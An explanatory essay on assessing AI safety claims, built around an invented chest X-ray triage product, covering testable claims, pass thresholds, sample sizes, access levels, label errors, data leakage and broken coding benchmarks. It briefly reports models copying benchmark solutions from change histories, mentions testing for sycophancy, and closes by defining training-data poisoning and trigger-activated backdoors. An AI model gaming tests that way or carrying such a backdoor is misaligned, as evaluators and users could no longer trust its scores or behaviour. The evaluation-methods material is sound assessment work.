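# Technical safety assessment of AI systems: testing data, model and deployed system, and what the evidence proves

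## What a technical safety assessment is

A technical safety assessment uses structured tests and inspection to examine whether the evidence supports claims about an AI system's safety. The assessor looks at the data developers used to build and test the system, the trained model, and the finished product in the setting where people use it. Developers assess their own products, and government institutes, commercial laboratories, and buyers such as hospitals also carry out assessments. Regulators, customers and insurers then have to decide how much to rely on the results.

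A technical safety assessment usually starts from an assertion such as "our system is safe", which no test result could contradict. A claim can be tested because it specifies what is being assessed, what it must do, under which conditions and to what standard. For example, a hospital might buy software that flags urgent chest X-rays so that a radiologist reads those first. The vendor's statement that the software is "safe for clinical use" is an assertion. A claim would be that, on adult X-rays from the hospital's own machines, the software flags at least a given share of collapsed lungs and each flag reaches the duty radiologist within a given time, with both figures specified.

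Outsiders also need access to the evidence. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how developers could make their claims checkable, explains that developers have legitimate reasons to keep trade secrets, personal data and easily misused systems private, but can also use these reasons as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same problem with the most capable general-purpose systems. Public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, or shows whether the result holds under other conditions or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Without these details, others can do little to check a reported accuracy figure.

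### Three levels, and a failure at each

The datasets, the trained model and the complete system in use can each fail while the other two look fine.

At the data level, the obvious problem is wrong labels. Each image in a chest X-ray dataset needs a label for what it shows, but radiologists do not have time to label hundreds of thousands of images by hand, so dataset builders often use programs to extract labels from the written reports. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of the CheXpert labeller, which parses free-text reports for 14 common findings. But reports and images do not always match. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) includes a comparison on 650 X-rays. The annotators who looked at the images initially marked fluid around the lung in 122 and 114 of them, and settled on 136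 after resolving their disagreements. Two annotators who worked from the reports marked it in 92 and 93.

Suppose the reports used to label the training images for the invented hospital's software often left out small collapsed lungs. The software learns to miss them, and a test set labelled from the same source counts each miss as correct, so the accuracy score is misleadingly high. Checking the installed product doesn't reveal the problem either, because the alerts the software does raise all arrive on time. To find the error, someone has to look at the images again. For *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), a radiologist did this with samples from two public collections. One sample was 714 randomly selected cases from a set of bone X-rays, which the radiologist relabelled without knowing the original labels.

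Even when the labels are correct, a model can behave differently on images from a new machine. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's software for reading mammograms (breast X-rays) on past scans of 115,973 women from five British screening services. The software would have recalled 6.3% of women for further examination on images from an older scanner, and 10.9% on images from a newer scanner by the same manufacturer. The team then ran the software silently at two services, where its recall rates were 11.3% and 12.3%, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader, and they had to reset the score above which it recommends a recall. They attributed this to differences between the 2016 images used to set the original cut-off and those of 2023. The model still separated cancers from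 healthy breasts about as well as before, but the original cut-off no longer suited its scores.

*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) cites a starker case, in which an AI reader began recalling about four times as many women after an image-processing upgrade whose effect was barely visible to the human eye. The audit itself covered 498 British mammography systems over about fourteen months and found seven machine models, several of them with six or seven software versions in use. An AI model could perform badly on images from one of these combinations even if every label in its developer's dataset were correct. Inspecting the data can show an assessor that a scanner is rare or missing, but someone has to run the AI model on that scanner's images to learn how it handles them. Checking that alerts reach the right screen is no substitute,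 because a system can deliver wrong alerts as reliably as right ones.

A system can fail even when its model raises a correct alert, if nobody reads the alert or acts on it. LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five hospital trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS), is the best evidence on this for chest X-rays. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, a companion study of the staff's experience, reports that the software had already shown high sensitivity and specificity, meaning it caught most abnormal X-rays and passed most normal ones. The trial, published as *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), analysed 93,326 X-rays. The software read X-rays throughout, and on randomly chosen days it also moved the abnormal ones up the queue. On those days the median wait for a written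 report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median wait for a CT scan, the more detailed examination that follows a suspicious X-ray, was 53 days with or without prioritisation.

The London hospital trust that led the trial quotes Woznitza as saying that the bottleneck comes after the report, in telling the patient and finding a CT appointment and a clinic slot (UCLH, 2026). An earlier study by members of the same team supports him. When radiographers reported X-rays on the spot and sent suspicious cases for CT the same day, the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

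Of the 558 patients in LungIMPACT who had lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the software marked abnormal but the radiologist reported as normal. These 53 patients waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-rays were marked abnormal by both. The radiologists may have seen the software's flags and overruled them. Software and radiologist disagreed on 28,261 X-rays in all, and expert review found that 21,511 of these needed no action. An accuracy test of the model could not have measured the 106-day wait.

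The boundary between model and system is partly a matter of choice. *AI Safety* (2026) separates failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the software, permissions and oversight around it, and adds that a model with all its safeguards can itself become one component of a larger system. The invented vendor's product is a complete system for the vendor but only one part of the hospital's system, so an assessor has to write down which of these systems the result is about.

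### Why most testing stops at the model

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) observes that a large share of evaluation research has gone into models, although people use AI through applications built on them. Xia and Zhu (2024) make the same point in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, using the example of a self-parking car. Testing the car's object recognition does not ensure the car is safe, because it also has to steer precisely and avoid obstacles.

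Models are easier to test than deployed systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that anyone with access to a model can run, and its scores can be compared between models and over time. Studies involving people are harder to interpret. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points to an experiment on planning biological attacks in which participants' expertise affected their success more than access to a language model did. Results are also hard to compare across deployments, and a developer often has the model but no access to the place where it will be used, such as a hospital.

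Still, Brundage and colleagues make a reasonable case for starting with models. They point out that an improvement by the developer reaches every application built on the model, and that an audit of a downstream company cannot be fully credible if nobody has audited the model it uses.

Users, however, interact with the application. The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes how one fault, inventing facts, can have different effects in different products. A general-purpose model may make up a historical event, a customer-service chatbot may make up a refund policy, and a system with authority to act may issue the wrong refund. A model that scores well on benchmarks can still fail once a company connects it to the company's own documents and filters, or once conversations run to many turns. A good filter may also make a product safer than its model, in which case an assessor who tested only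 the model would underrate the product's safety.

### Tests, controls and certificates

A test measures how the system behaves. The assessor runs the X-ray software on images for which experts have agreed the correct reading, and counts the misses. A control is a procedure, document or safeguard, and the assessor checks that it exists and works. The invented hospital might require a named radiologist to acknowledge every alert, and have an alarm for when the link to the X-ray machines drops. It might also have an agreement that nobody upgrades a machine's image processing without telling the vendor. That agreement could have given warning of the fourfold jump in mammogram recalls, which a test run before the upgrade would have missed.

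Reading the rulebook shows only that the rule exists. To find out whether it works, the assessor can disconnect the cable and see whether the alarm sounds, or count the unacknowledged alerts in a month of logs. Controls also keep a test result from becoming outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change the model or the software around it and users change their habits.

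Certifying an organisation's procedures is different from assessing the technical safety of its product. An overview by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong lists certification of products and certification of management systems separately, each under its own standard. A management-system certificate is evidence that a company has and follows procedures, such as those for handling complaints or reviewing changes, but the vendor can hold one and still sell software that misses collapsed lungs.

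Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, want auditors to examine the whole company, because testing one component in isolation can lead to the wrong conclusion about the overall risk, and because a model can do harm inside the company before any customer uses it. That seems right for developers of the most capable models. But auditors would still need to test the product as well, because a certificate for good procedures doesn't give an error rate for any particular product.

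### Who does the assessing

A developer that examines its own product carries out a first-party assessment, and a customer that examines it carries out a second-party assessment. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines a third party as independent of the provider and without a user's interest in the object being assessed. A consultant whom the developer hires and controls still counts as the first party. The terms come from trade in ordinary goods, where a standard example of a third party is a laboratory that tests a toy for heavy metals and belongs to neither the toy maker nor the buyer.

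In the invented example, the vendor's accuracy study is first-party, and the hospital's trial of the software on its past X-rays is second-party. The vendor can inspect the whole system but has a product to sell. The hospital knows its machines and its night shifts but probably cannot see inside the model. An outside laboratory, as a third party, has no stake in the sale, but Brundage and colleagues note that third parties often lack the access needed to judge the risk.

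Writers on AI auditing use terms such as "third party" in conflicting ways, which matters most when the vendor pays the laboratory. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, that laboratory can still be a third party as long as the vendor does not control it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) would class it as a second party, because it requires a third party to have no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls an outside auditor hired by the company "external" and reserves "third-party" for those the company did not hire, including regulators, journalists and non-profits. (ISO/IEC count regulators as second parties, because they represent users.) *Outsider Oversight* (2022) uses "second party" only for the other side of a contract, such as a public buyer, and notes that investigations by journalists and academics have exposed real weaknesses, although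 they are not conventionally counted as audits. Because the meaning varies, a buyer who reads "assessed by a third party" on a brochure should ask who chose the laboratory, who paid it, and who could have stopped it from publishing.

### Where the practice comes from

Technical safety assessment of AI draws on four fields, the oldest of which is product inspection. The ISO/IEC vocabulary grew out of a short list of terms for certifying manufactured goods, and the European Union's AI Act uses the phrase "conformity assessment" for its own legal procedure. Safety engineering, in fields such as railways and nuclear power, contributed the habit of asking how a whole installation could hurt someone. It also contributed the assurance case, a written argument that links a safety claim to its evidence. Software testers contributed the test case, an input with an expected outcome, and machine-learning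 researchers contributed the held-out test set, data the model did not see in training.

People from these fields brought their own terms. Xia and Zhu write that AI researchers concentrate on evaluating models, software engineers on assuring the quality of systems, and people in governance on assessing risks to individuals and society. They propose "evaluation" as the widest term, covering any judgment against criteria, whether or not anyone runs the system, and they include risk assessment within it. They use "testing" to mean running the model or system on chosen cases to see whether it behaves as expected. Brundage and colleagues instead use "assessment" as the wide term, covering both evaluation, which measures properties, and verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. ISO/IEC defines testing as determining a characteristic of an object by a set procedure, which need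 not involve running anything.

"Validated" is probably the word most likely to mislead a buyer. To a machine-learning engineer, it can mean that someone scored the model on a validation dataset after initial training. Xia and Zhu use "validation" to mean confirming that a system meets its users' intended uses. ISO/IEC use it to mean confirming that a claim about a future use is plausible, and reserve "verification" for claims about results already obtained. A vendor that calls its X-ray software validated may honestly mean that it scored the software on its own development data, while the hospital takes it to mean that the software will work on its wards.

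## Turning a safety assertion into a testable claim

Before the hospital can test the vendor's software, it has to replace words such as "safe" and "validated" with claims that a test could show to be false. Planning the test takes six steps. The assessor describes the system and its intended use, lists the hazards, writes claims about them, decides which results will count as a pass, works out what access the tests require, and sets how many tests to run.

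*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) advises auditors to define the claim before choosing a test. Auditors who start with an existing test tend to narrow the claim to what that test measures. For a system that writes medical notes, the Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends testing on summaries of consultations rather than multiple-choice questions, although multiple-choice tests are easier to find.

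### The system and its hazards

In the invented example, the hospital is buying the software for a small group of hospitals. The software gives each adult chest X-ray a score for collapsed lung and flags those that score above a cut-off. Radiologists still read the unflagged X-rays, but in the ordinary queue.

The description has to include the model version and the cut-off, which mattered so much for Google's mammography software. If the hospitals leave out the cut-off, the vendor could pass the test at one setting and install the product at another.

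The Singapore AI Safety Institute suggests looking for hazards by asking how each feature of the system can fail, which risks the existing safeguards leave open, what happens if a safeguard fails, and how serious each failure would be. In the hospitals, if the software misses a collapsed lung, the patient could wait for hours in the ordinary queue. Too many false flags would delay other urgent patients and might teach radiologists to ignore the flags. A correct flag might also never reach the duty radiologist. Engineers are unlikely to think of all these problems on their own, and Owotogbe and colleagues want clinical experts or other specialists to join before the scope and pass marks are settled.

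Skipping this step can produce a claim that a useless product would satisfy. If the hospitals' claim covered only missed collapsed lungs, software that flagged every X-ray would get a perfect score. The hospitals therefore need a second claim that limits false flags, and a third about how quickly flags arrive.

### The parts of a claim

Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. Owotogbe and colleagues require a robustness claim to state the object, the behaviour, the condition and the acceptance criterion. One of their examples is an image classifier that must keep a specified minimum accuracy when the images contain a specified amount of random noise. Passing this test would not show that the classifier can cope with other conditions, such as blur or fog.

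The same template works for safety claims in general, including the hospitals' claim about missed collapsed lungs.

| Part | What it settles | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What exactly is under test | The vendor's trained model, in a named version and at its installed cut-off |
| Behaviour | What it must do | Flag X-rays that show a collapsed lung |
| Condition | Where and on what the claim holds | Adult chest X-rays taken at the hospitals concerned |
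| Criterion | What counts as a pass | At most 5% missed, judged by a one-sided 95% confidence bound |

The bound is one-sided because the hospitals only need to know whether the miss rate is too high. With this criterion, a model whose true miss rate is above 5% has at most a one-in-twenty chance of passing.

If a safety claim is vague about the conditions it covers, a good test result can be irrelevant to it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two public collections of harmful prompts, which developers use to test language models, with 9,089 queries from real users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real queries. A clean result on such prompts doesn't establish an upper limit on how often the model causes harm in ordinary use, unless someone shows that the difference doesn't matter. Kaur adds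 that the real queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks.

Owotogbe and colleagues set out their four parts in a wider study of what a robustness audit should cover. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies, and derived 43 requirements, such as defining the audit's scope and checking the quality of test data. They then asked practitioners to rate the requirements. Of the ratings from the 128 people whose answers they kept, 81% were "agree" or "strongly agree".

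That support is weaker than it sounds, because most respondents had three years' experience or less in assessing robustness, and only 42 reported having done AI robustness auditing or assessment. Some requirements, such as checking the data for errors, are also hard to disagree with. The researchers have not tried the requirements in real audits, and they acknowledge that agreement among practitioners does not show that the requirements make audits better. The auditing firm Deloitte helped fund the work, but the researchers say it had no role in the design or analysis. The template is still useful, mainly because a claim with a missing part is easy to reinterpret later.

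### Choosing the pass mark

The 5% limit is an absolute threshold, meaning the system has to meet it however well other systems or people perform. Somebody has to justify the figure. In the example, the hospitals' clinicians accept some misses because a radiologist will still read every X-ray, but they want few enough that the software meaningfully helps urgent patients.

Some failures are unacceptable however rarely they occur. The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends identifying these in advance and requiring the developer to fix and retest any that appear, however well the system performs overall. The hospitals might apply this zero-tolerance threshold to flags attached to the wrong patient. A single such error would fail the software, but finding none would not prove that the true rate is zero. Retesting needs new cases, because a developer can fix the case that failed without fixing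 the underlying fault.

Where nobody can defend an absolute figure, the institute suggests a comparative threshold, such as the performance of the previous version, a similar product or a human doing the same job. But a poor comparator makes the threshold easy to meet, and comparisons can require many more tests. Kaur calculates that 299 tests without a failure are enough to support the claim that a model's failure rate is below 1%. An assessor would need about 3,700 tests of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one fails half as often as the other, at rates of 0.5% and 1%.

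The assessor has to fix the threshold before seeing the results. If the X-ray software fails, someone may point out that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were small and would have healed without treatment. Excluding small ones may be medically reasonable, but doing so at that point would turn a fail into a pass, and nobody could know whether the hospitals would have made the same exclusion after a good result. Kaur recommends that developers register the categories of harm, the failure rates they want to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before they decide whether to release a model. Drug regulators similarly came to expect researchers to register their trials in advance and make them large enough to detect the harm in question.

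### What access the claim requires

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, the assessor can send inputs to the system and see the outputs. Grey-box access also lets the assessor see some of the model's internal workings. With white-box access, the assessor can inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and internal calculations, and can train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as training data, source code and internal test results.

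The hospitals need only black-box access to test their claim about missed collapsed lungs. They can run the software on X-rays with known findings and count the misses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every audit should have at least this much access, because it provides evidence about the specific system under audit. The Singapore AI Safety Institute says evaluators should also access the system the way its users do, with the same filters and tools.

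But black-box testing cannot support a claim that the system will never fail because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The hospitals' claim assumes that future X-rays will resemble the ones in the test, and it allows for some misses. An assessor with black-box access also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the assessor may not know whether the model would have refused without the filter.

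White-box access is better suited to claims about the worst case. Suppose the vendor claims that small, deliberate changes to an image cannot make the model miss a collapsed lung. With access to the model's internal calculations, an assessor can work out which pixel changes would lower the score most, instead of searching for them blindly. Casper and colleagues also describe an auditor who wants to know whether a language model flatters users by changing its answers to suit their politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations. If a white-box auditor finds that the model's internal state does not reveal whether the user has mentioned being conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model will not adapt its answers. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for reading a model's internal state are still imperfect.

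Neither kind of access would show whether the vendor had trained the model on the hospitals' own test images. To determine that, the assessor needs outside-the-box access to the vendor's training records. If the hospitals write such a claim without arranging this access, they will have another assertion they cannot test. Owotogbe and colleagues want the audit to state what the auditor could not inspect and how this limits the conclusion.

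### How many tests

The simplest calculation is for a test with no failures. If a system fails at a true rate *p*, the chance that it passes one test is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. About 300 clean tests therefore support a claim of "under 1%", and about 3,000 support "under 0.1%". The exact numbers are 299 and 2,995.

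Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a drug trial has found no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 people, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for the side effect. For the X-ray software, that means checking whether the test labels include small collapsed lungs. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups. If 40 of 300 clean tests used images from portable machines, the results support "under 1%" overall but only "under 7.5%" for those machines. The paper also warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, because 3/*n* is an upper limit and the true rate may be far lower.

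Ninety-five per cent is a convention, and a cautious regulator might want more. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and who initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This regulator would need 915 tests without a failure to be satisfied that the model fails 0.5% of the time rather than 1%.

For the hospitals' 5% limit, 59 collapsed lungs without a miss would be enough. That test would be small but harsh, since a single miss would fail the software. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends choosing the number of tests to limit both the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one. Its example is a system whose true failure rate is about half the permitted rate, which for the X-ray software would be a miss rate of 2.5%. The binomial distribution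 gives the following figures.

| Collapsed lungs in the test | Most misses that still pass | Chance that a model missing 2.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 22% |
| 93 | 1 | 32% |
| 181 | 4 | 53% |
| 286 | 8 | 71% |
| 410 | 13 | 85% |

With 59 cases, the hospitals would reject this acceptable model more than three times out of four. Even with 410 cases, it can miss no more than about 3.2% of them if the hospitals are to show that its true miss rate is at most 5%. The first column counts only X-rays that show a collapsed lung. If one X-ray in a hundred does, the hospitals would have to search about 5,900 to find 59. Before running the model, they should count their confirmed cases and set the permitted number of misses.

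Adding cases after a disappointing result invalidates the calculation. Suppose an assessor tests software on 59 collapsed lungs and passes it if it misses none. If it fails, the assessor extends the test to 93 cases and allows one miss, and if it fails again, to 124 cases and allows two. Each test would be valid alone, but together they give a model that misses exactly 5% of collapsed lungs about a 9% chance of passing, nearly double the intended risk. Assessors who want to decide as they go need a method that allows for repeated checking, which 3/*n* does not. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes one in which testers keep updating an upper bound on the chance of meeting a failure they have not seen before, and stop once it falls below a limit set in advance.

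### When tests are not independent

The 3/*n* rule assumes that, given the true failure rate, the result of one test does not help predict the result of the next. Three X-rays of the same collapsed lung violate this assumption, because software that misses one will probably miss the others. Twenty versions of the same prompt to a language model also violate it.

Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of tests in a group of related ones and *ρ* measures how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results. With groups of 25 and a *ρ* of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Three hundred clean tests then count as about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and prefers to calculate the final figure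 with a statistical model of the grouping. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from an expert attacker as one trial if the attacker adapts each prompt to the last reply.

Language models also make it harder to define a single test, because they can answer the same prompt differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. A single run agreed with the majority verdict only 92.5% of the time, and the paper recommends at least three runs per prompt. But repeating a prompt does not add another independent prompt to the test. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, which sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and recorded harmful responses to four of the prompts. The report did not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers cannot work out how often a user would have received one.

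The hospitals can avoid much of this trouble by using one X-ray per patient and choosing patients at random from every site and machine covered by the claim. Three hundred error-free results from a single machine would provide little evidence about the others.

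## Assessing the data

The hospitals in the invented example now have a claim, a pass mark and a sample size. Their result will also depend on the images the vendor used to train the model and the images they use to test it. Faults in the training data can make the model worse. If the test data are faulty, the measurement will be wrong, and a bad model may pass or a good one fail.

Assessors can find definitions in ISO/IEC 5259, a series of five standards on data quality for machine learning. According to ISO (2024), Part 1 provides the terminology and Part 2 defines characteristics that an organisation can measure. Part 3 covers data quality management, but ISO notes that it does not define detailed methods or metrics. The published contents list for Part 2 includes 23 characteristics, among them traceability, representativeness, balance, accuracy and currentness. None of the 23 names refers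 directly to tampering or to overlap between training and test data, so an assessor needs other guidance for those checks.

### Provenance and permitted use

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people have done to it since. For each dataset, the assessor examines the source, the permissions, the version in use and the change log. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) classes these checks as controls. It suggests confirming that a developer logs every transformation of the data, tracks versions, ties each person's consent to a specific purpose, and keeps a datasheet, which describes a dataset's origin and contents.

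Buscemi and colleagues list nine checks under privacy and data governance, but only the one on encryption is a test. A reviewer could complete most of them without opening the data. None requires anyone to look at a label, even though Article 10 of the EU AI Act, the legal provision behind them, calls for data that is as free of errors as possible.

A complete log can still be wrong, so it helps to trace some records by hand. The hospitals' assessor might pick 50 training images and ask the vendor to show which hospital took each one, what permission covers its commercial use, and who or what produced its label. The result is the share of images that the vendor can trace. The check could fail on a batch from a data broker with no record of the original hospital, or on images that patients released for academic research only. The research-only restriction would not affect the software's accuracy,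 but it might force the vendor to retrain the model without those images. If the labels came from written reports, the assessor knows to look for small collapsed lungs that the reports left out.

Privacy measures can hinder later checks. Buscemi and colleagues sensibly want developers to replace patients' identities with codes, but the same patient may then have one code in the vendor's training data and another in the hospitals' test data. To check whether the two sets share patients, the vendor and the hospitals need a way to match identities without exchanging names, such as a body they both trust to do the comparison.

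### Coverage

The data should include the people and conditions that the claim covers. An assessor compares the dataset with the intended patients by age, sex, site, type of machine and anything else likely to affect the result, and counts the images in each group. The typical failure is a group with few or no images, such as patients imaged on portable machines at one of the hospitals. The hospitals can then collect more images of that group or leave it out of the claim.

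ISO/IEC 5259-2 lists representativeness and balance separately, and improving one can worsen the other. A test set that mirrored the hospitals' ordinary patients would contain very few collapsed lungs. Once the hospitals have found 400 cases, they might add only a few thousand clear X-rays. This more balanced set works for measuring what share of collapsed lungs the software misses. But it would overstate how often the software's flags are correct on the wards, where clear X-rays outnumber collapsed lungs by far more and produce a larger share of the flags.

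Some gaps do not show up in a table of ages and machines. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a study on predicting autism that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. The hospitals would make the same mistake if they dropped every X-ray on which their radiologists disagreed. The remaining labels would be more reliable, but the test would be too easy because many of the small collapsed lungs would be gone. Subtle differences in how hospitals produce their images can also go unnoticed, and Kapoor and Narayanan cite pneumonia models that did not generalize to a second hospital for this reason.

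### Label accuracy

To measure label error, an assessor draws a random sample and asks experts to label it again without seeing the original labels or the model's output. In the invented example, specialists re-read 300 images from the hospitals' test set and find nine wrong labels, or 3%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1.4% to 5.6%.

The test set includes 400 images labelled as collapsed lungs. A similar error rate would make about 12 of those labels doubtful, the same as the number of misses the hospitals will later attribute to the model. If none of the 12 doubtful images really shows a collapsed lung, and they are the 12 that the software "missed", it missed no real cases. If it instead flagged all 12 of them, it missed 12 of the 388 real cases, or 3.1%.

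Errors in the other direction could matter more. Suppose the specialists also found 20 collapsed lungs among the images labelled clear, and the software had flagged none of them. The misses would rise from 12 in 400 to 32 in 420, or 7.6%, well above the hospitals' 5% limit. The vendor will want the 12 misses reviewed, but reviewing those alone can only improve its score. The hospitals should have all 400 images re-read, along with a good sample of the clear ones, because they cannot assume that the overall rate of 3% applies to both groups.

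A label error rate of 3% is ordinary. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound and estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. The rate ranged from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to 10.12% in a set of quick sketches. The researchers used a program to flag labels that conflicted with a model's predictions. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets, and the researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

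On average, the workers confirmed only 51% of the flagged errors. A program like this is an easy way to choose which labels to re-read, but the number of flags is a poor estimate of the number of errors. The program can also miss errors, which is why Northcutt and colleagues say "at least". They acknowledge that even unanimous corrections were sometimes wrong.

Correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked. But on the mislabelled images alone, Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models were more likely than smaller ones to repeat the wrong label, apparently because they had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the smaller of two related models would have scored higher on corrected labels if mislabelled images had made up about 6% more of the test.

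### Broken tests in coding benchmarks

Newer benchmarks have a similar problem. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs and feature requests from real software projects. The model writes the code change, and automated tests that it cannot see determine whether the change works. These tests serve the same purpose as labels for images. Three experts independently reviewed each candidate task before OpenAI released the set in 2024, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited. OpenAI chose those 138 because one of its models did not solve them consistently, so the percentage does not apply to the whole set. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500, and did not cover the other 362.

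Many of the faulty tests rejected correct work. The tests for one task required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned. The tests for another checked for three repairs when the description asked for one.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and then audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The company has a stake in how benchmarks rank its models, but the finding is fairly credible because it led OpenAI to retract its own advice. The estimate could be low, since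 neither group reviewed the tasks the filter didn't flag.

By then the pass rate of the leading models had reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Lenient tests, which let incomplete fixes through, explain part of this. The engineers chose them as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark.

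Whether a test overstates or understates a model's ability matters for safety. OpenAI uses such results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models. Tests that reject correct work understate a model's ability. That is a nuisance for a developer advertising a coding assistant, but dangerous if the developer is claiming that the model lacks a harmful ability.

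### Overlap between training and test data

A model should be tested on data it has not already learned from. Otherwise, the result usually overstates its performance. Kapoor and Narayanan treat this overlap as one form of leakage, which they define as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that arises from how people collected, sampled or processed the data. The relationship is absent in real use, so the model loses its advantage there.

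Researchers have described eight types of leakage between training and test data. In the simplest, a team tests the model on its own training data. In others, copies of the same record or images of the same patient appear in both sets. A team may also use the whole dataset to choose which measurements the model will see, before setting the test data aside. In a prediction task, the training data may come from a later date than the test data.

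Sometimes the input data reveals the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. Similarly, a model meant to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays could learn to recognize the drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. It would do well on treated patients but could miss the untreated ones it is supposed to find.

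By 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan had found 22 reviews, from 17 fields, that reported leakage, affecting 294 papers. They also reanalysed studies predicting civil war, in which complex models had appeared to do much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Once they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared. By May 2024 their running list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, affecting 648 papers. Two of the radiology reviews on the list found problems in 16 of 62 papers and 39 of 50 papers, respectively.

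The longer list doesn't show that leakage is becoming more common, because its length depends on who has looked for leakage. But the problem has not gone away. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, published on AI Snake Oil, mentions leakage in a cancer paper in *Nature* that had over 600 citations before anyone found the error. A later review of cancer biomarkers, *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, still calls leakage a recurring problem.

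According to Princeton University's page, reading the civil war papers would not have exposed any of the errors. An assessor therefore needs the data, or at least the code and records that show how the developer divided it. For the X-ray software, the assessor would count the patients who appear in both the vendor's training data and the hospitals' test set. Comparing digital fingerprints (short codes computed from each file) finds exact copies, and a similarity search can find cropped or resized images. The assessor then removes any overlapping patients from the test set and scores the software again. A sharp drop would suggest that the original result depended on them. The vendor also has to choose the software's cut-off using images outside the test set, because a cut-off tuned to the test set will perform better on it than on new patients.

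Models that can search files may also find the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. For tests of this kind, the assessor has to check what the model can access during the test as well as what was in its training data.

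### Tampering

Training data can also be corrupted deliberately, which is called poisoning. Attackers can use it to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Language models are exposed to poisoning because much of their training data is public text from the internet, which almost anyone can add to.

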